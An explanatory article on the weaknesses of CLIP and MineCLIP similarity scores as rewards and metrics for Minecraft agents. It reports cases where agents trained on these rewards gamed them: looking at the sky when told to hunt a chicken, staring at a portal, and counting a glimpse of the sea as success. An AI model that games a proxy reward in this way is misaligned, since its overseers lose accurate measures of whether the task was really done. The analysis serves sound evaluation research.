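# Why CLIP image-text similarity is a weak measure of whether a game agent has carried out an abstract instruction

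## What is a CLIP score, and how is it used to judge a game agent?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is an AI model that OpenAI released in 2021. It converts images and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers). A picture and a caption that suits it get similar vectors, so a program can compare any picture with any sentence by computing how close their vectors are. The result is called a CLIP score, or similarity score, and people use it to search photo collections and grade captions.

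Researchers also use CLIP scores to judge game agents, which are programs that receive the game's screen and choose what to do next. Many agents now take instructions in plain English, so researchers need a way to check whether an agent carried them out. If the instruction is "obtain one diamond", they can check the game's record of the player's belongings. If it is "build a beautiful house", no entry in that record corresponds to success, and human judges are slow and expensive. A similarity score between the screenshots and the instruction is cheap and can be computed for any sentence. It is a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one they care about. Whether it is a good proxy depends on what the score means, which depends on how CLIP produces its vectors.

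### How CLIP learns which caption goes with which image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into vectors called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together to predict which text belongs to which image, using 400 million images from the internet paired with the text that appeared alongside them. They chose this task because it was easier than their first one, which required a model to produce the exact words of each caption. That model learned slowly, since the text next to a picture on the web can be almost anything.

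The encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions at once. In CLIP's case N was 32,768. The program compares every image with every caption, which gives N × N similarity values, and only N of these belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both networks so that the true pairs score high and all the other pairings score low. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image half of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, like this:

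$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image and $y_j$ the embedding of the j-th caption, both scaled to length one. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own caption among all N captions in the batch. If that probability is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the image adds nothing to the loss. The other half of the loss uses the probability of each caption's own image among all N images, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and dividing by a small $\tau$ magnifies small differences between similarities. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters, and the final value was 1/100.

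The product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In a two-dimensional example, a screenshot has the embedding (3, 4), the sentence "waves on a beach" has (4, 3), and the sentence "a dark cave" has (5, 0). Each vector has length 5. The cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the two lengths. For the beach this gives (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, and for the cave (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.6. Doubling the screenshot's vector to (6, 8) changes neither result, because the cosine depends only on direction. It is 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

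If these two sentences were the only candidates, a temperature of 1 would give the beach sentence a probability of 59%. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the probability is effectively 100%.

CLIP's training data contain no labels for whether an instruction was carried out. When a researcher enters "build a house", the text encoder processes the words as it would a caption, and the score measures how well they describe the screenshot. A screenshot of a house can therefore score well even if the house was there before the agent arrived.

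### Why the raw number has no pass mark

A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but CLIP scores usually fall in a much narrower range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to grade image captions, and on literal descriptions of photographs its scores agreed with human ratings better than older measures did. They never observed a negative cosine, and the values ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, so even a good match scored far below 0.9. They multiplied the scores by 2.5 to make them easier to read, which spreads the range over 0 to 1 but adds no information.

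The loss formula explains part of this. If an image has two candidate captions with similarities of 0.27 and 0.25, a temperature of 1/100 gives the first a probability of 88%. Raising both similarities by 0.1, to 0.37 and 0.35, leaves that probability unchanged because the formula depends only on differences. Training therefore doesn't push scores toward any particular value, as long as the right caption scores higher than the others in its batch.

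Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the space. Every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1, and for 5,000 captioned photographs the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Each region is also narrow. Two photographs picked at random had an average cosine of 0.47, whereas the highest cosines Hessel and colleagues saw between images and captions were about 0.4. A photograph is therefore usually closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

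Researchers disagree about where this separation comes from. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random starting weights, which place each encoder's output in its own narrow cone, and to the loss, which then keeps the cones apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested the role of the starting weights. They trained two image encoders on handwritten digits and gave both the same starting weights, so there was no gap at first. A gap still opened at low temperatures. They argue that the bottom of the fraction shrinks when all images move away from all captions, which lowers the loss without improving the matching. The networks were tiny, but CLIP's temperature is at the low end where the effect appeared, so the loss alone seems sufficient to produce a gap.

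The typical score also varies from one sentence to the next. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which concerns image search for testing automated cars, reports that the range of CLIP distances depends on the search phrase, which rules out a fixed threshold. The scale depends on the model too. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compares text-only encoders and finds that a threshold of 0.8 accepts 17.5% of the sentence pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. So a threshold that suits "find the ocean" may be useless for "dig a hole", and it has to be set again whenever the model changes.

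One remedy is calibration. Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, pass the similarity $s$ through the function $\sigma(\alpha s + \beta)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from matched and mismatched examples. They compare the results with people's ratings, but on only 25 image-text pairs. Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it cannot change the order of the scores, so a failed attempt that outscored a successful one before calibration still does afterwards.

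The other common remedy is to supply rival sentences. Radford and colleagues classified images with CLIP this way, by writing one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a dog", and choosing the sentence with the highest probability. The method suits classification because the right answer is always on the list. With a game agent, the right answer may be that nothing has happened, and the result then depends on which rivals are listed. If a screenshot of an empty field has a cosine of 0.22 with "build a house", that sentence gets a probability of 95% against three rivals at 0.18, but 25% against three rivals at 0.22, even though the screenshot is the same.

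### Minecraft and the tasks that only a viewer can judge

Much of the work on scoring agents this way uses Minecraft, a game in which players roam a world made of blocks, dig up materials and build with them. The game has no fixed storyline and no score to maximise, so it is convenient for testing open-ended instructions. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a research platform with more than 3,000 tasks, each with a goal in English, and divided nearly all of them into two classes.

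Each of the 1,581 programmatic tasks comes with a success function, which is code that reads the game state (the game's own record of what is true in it) and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For the task "Find material and craft a gold pickaxe", the function checks whether the pickaxe exists. *EviCraft* (2026), a recent Minecraft benchmark, still uses this kind of check. It samples the game state, not the screen image, every 20 ticks of the game clock and tests it against 22 milestones. For a milestone that involves an item, the code looks for the item in the 36 inventory slots, in either hand and in the armour slots.

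The 1,560 creative tasks have no success function. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of them by hand, including "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". They took another 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the remaining 302 with the language model GPT-3.

The name is a little misleading, because a task can be put in this class for a practical reason. "Find an ocean" counts as creative even though its meaning is clear. The simulator does not store the locations of oceans in a randomly generated world, and searching the world block by block would take too much computation. Other tasks in the class, like the haunted house, are abstract instructions, where no particular visible thing settles whether the agent succeeded. Showing that a score works for the ocean task therefore doesn't show that it works for the haunted house.

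### MineCLIP

Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on Minecraft videos, to judge the creative tasks. Its main difference from CLIP is that it scores a 16-frame video clip instead of a single picture.

The text encoder and the image encoder both start from CLIP's weights. The image encoder turns each of the 16 frames into a vector of 512 numbers, and an aggregator merges these vectors into one embedding for the video clip. Fan and colleagues made two versions of the aggregator. The first averages the vectors, which is fast but gives the same result if the frames run backwards. The second is a small two-layer transformer, a type of neural network that can take the order of its inputs into account. Two small adapter layers follow the aggregator. Most of the original CLIP stays frozen, and training changes only the last two layers of each encoder and the new parts.

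The training data came from more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage. Fan and colleagues listed the creatures, blocks and items in the game and searched the transcripts for those words, which gave them 640,000 passages. They extended each passage to between 16 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose a random moment within it, and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around that moment. They trained the model on 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, with the passage as the caption. They used the same loss as CLIP, which trains the model to match each clip to its own passage among those in the batch.

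Two features of these data affect what the score can mean. The search words were names of things, so every passage mentions an object or creature but may not contain a verb. The text is also just what the player was saying at the time. If a player says "now I need to find some sheep" over footage of an empty hillside, that sentence becomes the correct caption for the hillside in the training data.

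MineCLIP also scores an agent on a short window, its latest 16 consecutive frames. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 0.05 seconds per frame for a closely related Minecraft platform. At that rate, the window lasts 0.8 seconds, so no single score can cover the whole process of building a house.

### From a score to a verdict

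An agent's attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of its observations and actions. Judging whether the trajectory is a success or a failure takes several steps, and the researcher makes a choice at nearly every one.

The researcher first chooses which frames to score. Five minutes of play at 20 frames a second produces 6,000 frames, so the researcher can sample some at regular intervals or, with MineCLIP, slide the 16-frame window along the recording. The encoder then embeds each frame or window. The instruction is embedded only once because it stays the same throughout. The researcher compares each frame or window embedding with the instruction embedding, using either plain cosine similarity or a probability relative to rival sentences, then has to reduce the resulting scores to one number and compare it with a threshold.

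Fan and colleagues took the mean over the whole trajectory. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), which applies CLIP to video outside Minecraft, defines two alternative scores, one as the maximum over all frames and the other as the mean of the K best frames for each sentence. The second score equals the maximum when K = 1 and the mean over all frames when K is the number of frames.

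To set the threshold, Fan and colleagues collected 200 trajectories per task, 100 that human judges had labelled as successes and 100 as failures. They split the scores into two groups using K-means clustering, which groups numbers around central values, and put the threshold halfway between the two centres. This method does not use the labels, and it would split the scores into two groups even if all 200 trajectories were failures, so the failures with higher scores would pass.

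Using the mean frame score instead of the maximum can change which of two attempts ranks higher. In one invented ten-frame attempt at "find the ocean", the agent crosses a hilltop, has the whole sea in view for one frame, and walks back inland. In another, also ten frames long, the agent reaches the shore early and stays there, with sand filling half the picture. The first attempt could have the higher maximum and the second the higher mean.

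| Attempt | Frame scores | Mean | Maximum | Mean of best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single glimpse | nine at 0.18, one at 0.34 | 0.196 | 0.34 | 0.212 |
| Long stay | two at 0.18, eight at 0.28 | 0.260 | 0.28 | 0.280 |
| Halfway threshold | | 0.228 | 0.31 | 0.246 |

The long stay succeeds and the glimpse fails under both the mean and the mean of the five highest scores. Using the maximum reverses both verdicts.

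Fan and colleagues describe the task as finding an ocean and moving close to it, so the mean gives the right result here. The reason is questionable, though, because the mean measures how much of the attempt the agent spent with water in view. A third agent might wander inland for eight frames and reach the shore for the last two. If its frames score 0.18 eight times and 0.28 twice, the mean is 0.20 and the maximum is 0.28, so the agent fails by every column in the table even though it found the ocean.

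### The score as a metric and as a reward

So far the score has served as a metric, computed after the agent has played. Hessel and colleagues used CLIP this way to evaluate captions. In Minecraft, Fan and colleagues found that MineCLIP closely matched human labels on the first four creative tasks they tried, and less closely on harder ones.

Some researchers skip the threshold and compare agents by their average score. Malato and colleagues did this for five agents on "find ocean" and "dig a hole". The averages ranged from 19.82 to 20.47 on the first task and from 20.20 to 20.97 on the second. (A cosine cannot exceed 1, so these figures must include some scaling factor.) Most of the standard deviations were around 1, larger than any gap between the agents. One agent, trained by a method called GAIL, completed none of the four programmatic tasks in the same study, yet it had the second-highest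 average on "find ocean". Perhaps the five agents were equally good at finding oceans, or perhaps the score barely changes when an agent finds one. The averages alone are not enough to tell which.

The second role of a CLIP score is as a reward, the number a learning agent is trained to increase. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward at each step, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used the plain cosine between the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward for a simulated robot.

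They also dealt with the missing zero point by adding a baseline sentence, in this case just "a humanoid robot". Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each of length one. Their adjusted reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L(s)$ is the point closest to $s$ on the line through $b$ and $g$. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. As $\alpha$ rises, the reward depends less and less on features of the image that have nothing to do with the difference between a robot and a kneeling robot, such as the colour of the floor.

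Fan and colleagues used rival sentences for the same purpose. For "shear a sheep" the rivals included "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". If $P$ is the probability of the true instruction and $N$ is the number of sentences, the reward is $\max(P - 1/N,\ 0)$. With four sentences, blind guessing would give a probability of 0.25, so a probability of 0.60 gives a reward of 0.35 and a probability of 0.20 gives no reward. *FOUNDER* (2025), a later work on open-ended agents, still used this formula for one of its comparison methods in Minecraft. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with a threshold, which equals the similarity when it exceeds a set value and is zero otherwise. This keeps small, meaningless fluctuations from affecting the agent.

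A CLIP score that wrongly counts a glimpse of the sea as success has different effects as a metric and as a reward. As a metric, it gives the evaluator one wrong entry in a table and doesn't change the agent's behaviour. When the same score is used as a reward, training pushes the agent towards hilltops, where it can see the sea. The agent gets thousands of tries, so exploiting a flaw that rarely shows up in ordinary play can become its main habit.

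*MINEDOJO* used MineCLIP as the only training reward for its four creative tasks. It also used the transformer version of MineCLIP, which had supplied the reward for some of the agents, to judge whether the agents' attempts were successful.

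## How well do the scores agree with human judges in Minecraft?

Fan and colleagues checked MineCLIP against human judges on the same four creative tasks: "find a nether portal" (a glowing purple doorway to another world in the game), "find an ocean", "dig a hole" and "put carpets on the floor". For each task, they scored the 200 labelled attempts, half successes and half failures, with both versions of MineCLIP and with the original CLIP. They then converted the scores into verdicts and compared them with the human labels.

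They report the agreement as an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of passed attempts that really were successes. Recall $R$ is the share of real successes that passed. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of successes that passed, $FP$ is the number of failures that passed (false positives), and $FN$ is the number of successes that did not pass. The figures below are percentages.

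| Task | MineCLIP (transformer) | MineCLIP (averaging) | Original CLIP | Passing every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 | 66.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 66.7 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 66.7 |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 | 66.7 |

Fan and colleagues give no baseline, so the one in the last column is calculated. A judge who passes every attempt without watching it has a recall of 1. Half the attempts are successes, so the precision is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. A judge who tosses a coin has a precision and a recall of 0.5, so F1 is 50%. The original CLIP scored below the pass-everything baseline on two of the four tasks, the portal and the carpet, and close to the coin-toss score on both.

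MineCLIP did far better. Its lowest figure, 97.4, corresponds to about five mistakes in 200 attempts. (Two mistakes would give 99.0 and three would give 98.5, so the 98.7 for the portal may be an average, or come from a slightly different number of attempts.)

A low F1 is harder to interpret than a high one, because the formula leaves out the failures that the model correctly rejected. An F1 of 48.7 could mean that CLIP passed 37 successes and 15 failures, and so classified 61% of the attempts correctly. It could also mean that CLIP passed 56 successes and 74 failures, and classified only 41% correctly. So CLIP may have sorted the portal attempts somewhat better or somewhat worse than a coin toss.

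Fan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's good result on the ocean came from texture. Real oceans and holes have textures like those in the game, so a model trained on ordinary photographs can recognise them. Nothing in ordinary photographs looks much like a Nether portal. Further training on Minecraft videos closed this gap, and for these four tasks MineCLIP is a good stand-in for a human judge, at least on attempts like those in the test.

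### What the four tasks leave untested

All four instructions refer to something that is plainly visible once the agent has succeeded, even "dig a hole", which describes an action but leaves a hole. A model could therefore get a high F1 score by detecting water, purple light, carpet or a pit, if failed attempts rarely showed these things. Fan and colleagues do not describe how close the failures came to succeeding. An attempt in which the agent sees the ocean from a hill and turns back is much harder to reject than one in which it only wanders through a forest, so the F1 score depends on how many attempts of each kind the judges included.

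Fan and colleagues define the portal task as finding a portal, moving close to it and then entering the Nether through it, but the sentence MineCLIP compares with the video is only "find a nether portal". An agent that walks up to the portal and stops has done what the sentence describes without completing the task. If many of the failures were like this, an F1 of 100 would be surprising.

The averaging version of MineCLIP ignores the order of the frames, so it gives the same score to a clip of an agent laying a carpet and to that clip in reverse, where the carpet disappears. This version still matched or beat the transformer version on all four tasks, so the order of frames within a clip was evidently not needed to separate these successes from these failures.

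The transformer version does not register much order over a whole attempt either. Fan and colleagues average the results from all the 16-frame windows. If they averaged the probabilities, shuffling the windows would leave the result unchanged. They may instead have averaged the reward that they used to train agents on these tasks, which is the change in probability from one step to the next, $r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$. In that case nearly everything cancels:

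$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(P_t - P_{t-1}) = \frac{P_T - P_0}{T}$$

Only the first and last windows and the number of steps $T$ would then matter. The description mentions "step-wise rewards" but doesn't specify which kind. Under either reading, the order of events in the middle of the attempt doesn't affect the verdict.

The way the threshold was set also makes the test easier than ordinary use. Fan and colleagues set it by clustering the scores of the same 200 attempts they used to compute F1. The clustering did not use the labels, but the attempts were split equally between successes and failures, which suits a method that looks for two groups. A researcher with a new agent does not know the proportion of successes in advance.

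The proportion of successes among the attempts matters even if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a model passes 99% of successes and 1% of failures. On a set with equal numbers of each, its precision and F1 are both 99%. If an agent succeeds only once in 100 attempts, then 10,000 attempts contain 100 successes, of which 99 pass, and 9,900 failures, of which 99 also pass. Half of the reported successes are now false, and F1 falls to about 66%, although the model's pass rates for successes and failures haven't changed. Evaluators face this problem with weak agents on hard tasks, where they most need to know whether a rare success is real.

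### Five harder tasks, on YouTube footage

Fan and colleagues also tried five tasks that they considered much more complex in meaning. For these, they annotated 50 YouTube video segments per task instead of using attempts by agents. They then ran the models on the segments "against a negative set", meaning videos that should not pass.

| Task | MineCLIP (transformer) | MineCLIP (averaging) | Original CLIP |
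|---|---|---|---|
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |

The baseline for these F1 scores is unknown because Fan and colleagues do not give the size of the negative set. If all 50 segments show successes and there are $M$ negative videos, labelling every video a success gives an F1 of 100/(100 + M). With 50 negatives this baseline is 66.7%, which is higher than the transformer version's 63.7% for the house. With 200 negatives, the number there would be if the segments for the other four tasks served as negatives, the baseline is 33.3% and 63.7% is a respectable result.

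The content of the negative set matters as much as its size. If the negatives are videos about other subjects, the models only had to distinguish footage of houses from footage of, say, minecarts. Judging an agent requires distinguishing a finished house from a failed attempt, which might be a few rows of blocks in a field. YouTube players also tend to finish what they build, and their videos are the kind of material MineCLIP was trained on. The scores are therefore probably higher than they would be on an agent's clumsy attempts.

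The comparison between models is safer, since all three were tested on the same videos. The transformer version beat the averaging version by 26 points on the house. Frame order may help there, or the transformer may combine the frames better. On the swimming pool, the transformer version lost by almost 10 points. The original CLIP beat the averaging version on the house even though it had no extra training on Minecraft.

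Fan and colleagues present MineCLIP as a proof of concept and still recommend human judgement as an alternative. Their two tests together cover nine of the 1,560 creative tasks.

### A wider comparison by another team

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, tested MineCLIP on a broader range of tasks. They collected 500 recordings of agents and human players on 60 tasks and recruited 20 expert Minecraft players to assess them. The experts watched two attempts at the same task and judged which was better, or whether they were tied or both bad. Zheng and colleagues then measured how well MineCLIP predicted the winner in the 236 pairs that had a clear one.

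The F1 scores were 73 for mining, 45 for building, 44 for crafting, 11 for survival and 0 for exploration, an average of 34.6. Random guessing would score about 50 if each side wins equally often, so only the mining result is clearly better than guessing. GPT-4o, a general model, averaged 84.0 on the same test when Zheng and colleagues gave it written criteria and frames from the videos.

MineCLIP could have judged some exploration pairs correctly and still scored zero there, despite its perfect score for finding an ocean. If "the first is better" counts as the positive answer, a judge who always chooses the second attempt gets an F1 of 0 while being right about half the time. Part of the poor result may therefore come from how the scores were converted into choices. Some categories may also contain few pairs, since 236 pairs across five categories average fewer than 50 each.

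Even so, the gap between 34.6 and the high nineties is too large for such details alone to explain. The two tests measure different things. In the four-task test, MineCLIP had to separate successes from failures, and one look at the screen may often have been enough. When two attempts are compared, both can show the right objects, and the experts may prefer one because the player worked faster or got further. Zheng and colleagues conclude that MineCLIP captures the meaning of whole events poorly. Their result suggests that the agreement Fan and colleagues found does not extend to finer judgements of quality, or to most other kinds of task.

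Human judges do not agree perfectly with one another either. When several experts rated the same recording, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An automatic score therefore could not match every judge on a task like "build a beautiful house".

Malato and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence. Their five agents had nearly identical average MineCLIP scores on "find ocean" and "dig a hole". They also compared the same five methods on finding a cave, using an image classifier instead of MineCLIP. They trained the classifier to recognise caves, and it was right on 97.89% of its validation images. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave. The success rates were 0%, 15%, 25%, 30% and 40%. GAIL, the method at 0%, had the second-highest MineCLIP average for finding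 an ocean.

Methods that differed this much at one kind of search got almost the same average MineCLIP scores on another. This does not prove that the averages were wrong, because caves and oceans are different goals and an agent can come across an ocean by luck.

### Grading agents with the score that trained them

The human labels are also supposed to support a second set of results, the success rates measured with MineCLIP for agents trained on MineCLIP rewards. Using the same model for training and evaluation is circular, even if its F1 on the labelled attempts is high.

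Suppose MineCLIP gives a high score both to a real hole and to a patch of dark ground seen from close up. If only one of the 200 labelled attempts contains such a patch, the mistake hardly affects F1. But an agent in training may learn that looking at dark ground earns as much reward as digging. When MineCLIP then grades the finished agent, the same error makes it count these attempts as successes. The high published success rate would then measure how well the agent had learned to raise its MineCLIP score.

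Human labels could remove this circularity if people labelled attempts by the finished agents. Fan and colleagues describe how the 200 attempts were labelled but not who or what played them. If the attempts came from human players or from agents early in training, they would contain few of the tricks that an agent learns later.

The circularity also affects comparisons between agents. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents trained with MineCLIP learn these tasks better than agents trained with the original CLIP, but the transformer version of MineCLIP that judged the agents also supplied the reward for some of the MineCLIP agents. On three of the four tasks, it still gave higher success rates to agents trained with the averaging version than to agents trained on its own reward. However, the two versions share their starting weights and training videos, so they probably share many mistakes,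 and using one to check the other is only a weak safeguard.

Programmatic tasks avoid this problem because the game state determines whether the agent succeeded. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the official MineCLIP reward for "hunt a chicken" and found that they tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because this earned a high reward. Their success rate, measured from the game state, was 0%. If success had been measured by MineCLIP scores instead, some of this behavior might have counted as hunting.

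### STEVE-1: steering and grading with the same embeddings

Circular evaluation can also arise without a reward. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built an agent that takes MineCLIP embeddings as goals. They started from VPT, a model trained to imitate human players from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. They then picked random moments from recordings of play and computed the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames at each one. The model received this embedding as its goal and learned to predict the actions that led to that moment, over stretches of at most 200 timesteps, or about ten seconds. For written instructions, a small extra network converts the sentence's embedding into that of a suitable video clip.

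Lifshitz and colleagues evaluated STEVE-1 on 11 short tasks, such as breaking leaves, collecting seeds and looking at the sky. Each attempt lasted 3,000 timesteps (two and a half minutes). Throughout, they computed the cosine distance between the goal embedding and the embedding of the agent's recent frames, and they kept the smallest value. A small distance means a high similarity, so this is equivalent to taking the maximum score. An attempt can therefore score well if the agent's recent frames match the goal closely at just one of almost 3,000 timesteps.

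The distances form a grid, with the 11 goals given to the agent along one side and the 11 goals it was measured against along the other. If the agent follows its goals, the attempt closest to "collect seeds" should be one where the goal was to collect seeds. With video clips as goals, this held for 9 of the 11 tasks. In the other two, the measure mixed up digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater.

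In this comparison, both the goal and the attempt are video, so the grid tests whether MineCLIP can match one clip to another, which is easier than matching a clip to words. Lifshitz and colleagues also made a grid for written instructions and report that the right goal gave the smallest distance in most cases.

Both confusions are understandable, because an agent that digs in a field will pick up dirt and one that goes underwater is usually swimming. The game state can still distinguish collecting dirt from digging. Lifshitz and colleagues counted the dirt in the agent's inventory after various written instructions and found an average of 9.2 blocks for "get dirt" and 3.9 for "dig as far as possible". The 95% confidence intervals, 5.7 to 12.7 and 2.8 to 5.0, do not overlap. The confusion arose with video goals, however, so the conditions were not identical. A longer instruction that repeated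 the request for dirt in several ways raised the average to 26.7 blocks. The smallest distance is poorly suited to detecting such an improvement because it depends on a single moment, while dirt accumulates over the whole attempt.

Both the programmatic measures and the MineCLIP scores indicate that STEVE-1 broadly follows its goals. Given the relevant written instruction, it collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without any goal, and it travelled 4.3 times as far. The programmatic measures cover only these four quantities, and the item counts record the most that the agent held at any one time, so they miss items that it used up along the way. Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP because programmatic checks were not practical for the wider set of tasks.

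MineCLIP's mistakes can affect both the agent's behaviour and the score it receives. Lifshitz and colleagues noticed that when they gave STEVE-1 a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. They think this tendency to generalise probably comes from the MineCLIP embeddings. If the embeddings for punching a cow and punching a pig are close together, the agent has little information about which animal to look for. The distance between the goal and the attempt is then also small, so the evaluation records a near match. The researchers also used MineCLIP to help choose the goals. They searched their recordings for the clips closest to a written prompt, then picked one by hand that clearly showed the task.

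Picking clips by hand was worthwhile. When Lifshitz and colleagues used MineCLIP to find training clips for the extra network automatically, many of the clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. Goals like these made STEVE-1 avoid breaking blocks. They corrected for this by taking the embedding from eight timesteps later, when the player was more likely to have broken the block.

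The researchers also reviewed the evaluation videos themselves to check whether the MineCLIP distances matched human judgement. Both the review and the distances showed that the agent mostly did best at a task when it had been given that task, but the researchers found three exceptions, while the distances showed two. Only one pair, swimming and going underwater, was an exception in both. The other exception in the distances was digging and dirt, which the researchers did not find to be a problem. They instead found problems with leaves and wood, and with swimming and exploring, that the distances had not shown.

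## Why does the score follow the objects in view and not what the agent did?

An instruction such as "milk a cow" names an action and an object, but MineCLIP's score depends mostly on the object. Jiang and colleagues found that the model gives similarly high rewards whenever the named object is on screen, whatever the agent is doing. An agent that holds a bucket up to a cow and an agent that watches the cow from across a field can therefore get similar scores.

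Jiang and colleagues give no figures for this observation, but two of them, Jiang and Lu, give an example in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They recorded the MineCLIP reward while an agent approached a cow it was supposed to milk. The reward was 0.856 at frame 25, 0.574 at frame 35 and 0.600 at frame 45, so it was highest when the cow was farthest away. Cai, Wang and colleagues had already suspected a similar problem in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023). Agents trained with MineDojo's method succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on three of the paper's tasks, and the researchers blamed a reward that did not rise consistently as the agent neared its target.

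One recorded attempt is weak evidence, so Jiang and Lu also compared the reward with the true distance to the animal over 10,000 steps in each of four hunting tasks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the reward always rises as the distance falls and 0 if the reward has no tendency to rise or fall with distance. The correlation for MineCLIP's reward ranged from −0.37 for the cow to −0.59 for the sheep, so the reward carries some information about distance. But they counted an animal that was out of sight as infinitely far away, so even a score that depended only on whether the animal was visible would have a negative correlation.

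Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *VLM-AR3L*. They gave several models 100 pairs of images per task and counted how often each model picked the image that better matched the goal. MineCLIP was right on 45% of the pairs for fighting a spider, 56% for milking a cow, 55% for shearing a sheep and 39% for hunting a cow. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 100 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model that can compare images, scored between 76% and 82% on the same tasks. MineCLIP was trained on 16-frame clips, so testing it on single images may have put it at a disadvantage. However, the original CLIP is designed for single images, and it scored only 50% to 64%. A model that only recognises cows can't tell which image better matches the goal if both show the cow.

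### Why recognising the object is enough in training

The training text is part of the cause, because Fan and colleagues selected only passages that name a thing. Players also talk about things a great deal. Jiang and Lu ranked the words in the subtitles of MineDojo's videos with TF-IDF, a formula that gives high scores to words that are frequent in some texts and rare in the rest. They left out words such as "we" and "is", took the top 100, and removed the verbs and some irrelevant nouns. That left 71 names of things, from "diamond" to "sky", so at most 29 of the 100 words were verbs. Common verbs such as "get" and "make" would rank low under this formula, so the count probably understates how often players mention actions. But those verbs also give little information about which action is taking place.

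The training loss adds to the problem because it only requires the model to pick out a clip's own passage from the others in the batch. Suppose a batch has 64 clips, one of which shows a player milking a cow. If the model can't tell the passages apart, it assigns each a probability of 1/64, and the clip's loss is ln 64 ≈ 4.16. If the model recognises only the cow, and just one other passage mentions cows, it can split the probability between those two passages, which reduces the loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

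Recognising the animal has removed five-sixths of the loss. Learning what milking looks like could remove the last sixth, but only if the other passage about cows describes a different activity. If no other passage mentions a cow, the model can find the right one without learning anything about the action. But an agent trying to milk a cow may have the cow in view for most of the attempt, and then only the action separates success from failure.

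Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that a model can get better at matching clips to passages without becoming a better reward. They trained one version of MineCLIP on clips with high overall similarity to their passages. For a second version, they gave priority to clips in which the named object filled much of the frame. The first version was slightly better at retrieval, ranking the right passage first for 12.7% of clips, against 12.4%, and the right clip first for 14.1% of passages, against 13.1%. But agents trained with the second version were more successful at hunting cows (17.3% against 12.1%) and milking them (84.4% against 80.7%), though slightly worse at shearing sheep. This is only weak support, because the differences are small and the hunting results varied widely between training runs.

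### The agent that stared at the portal

Fan and colleagues ran into the problem when they used MineCLIP's probabilities as a reward for tasks with static objects, such as "find a nether portal". The trained agent could end up staring at the object without moving closer or interacting with it.

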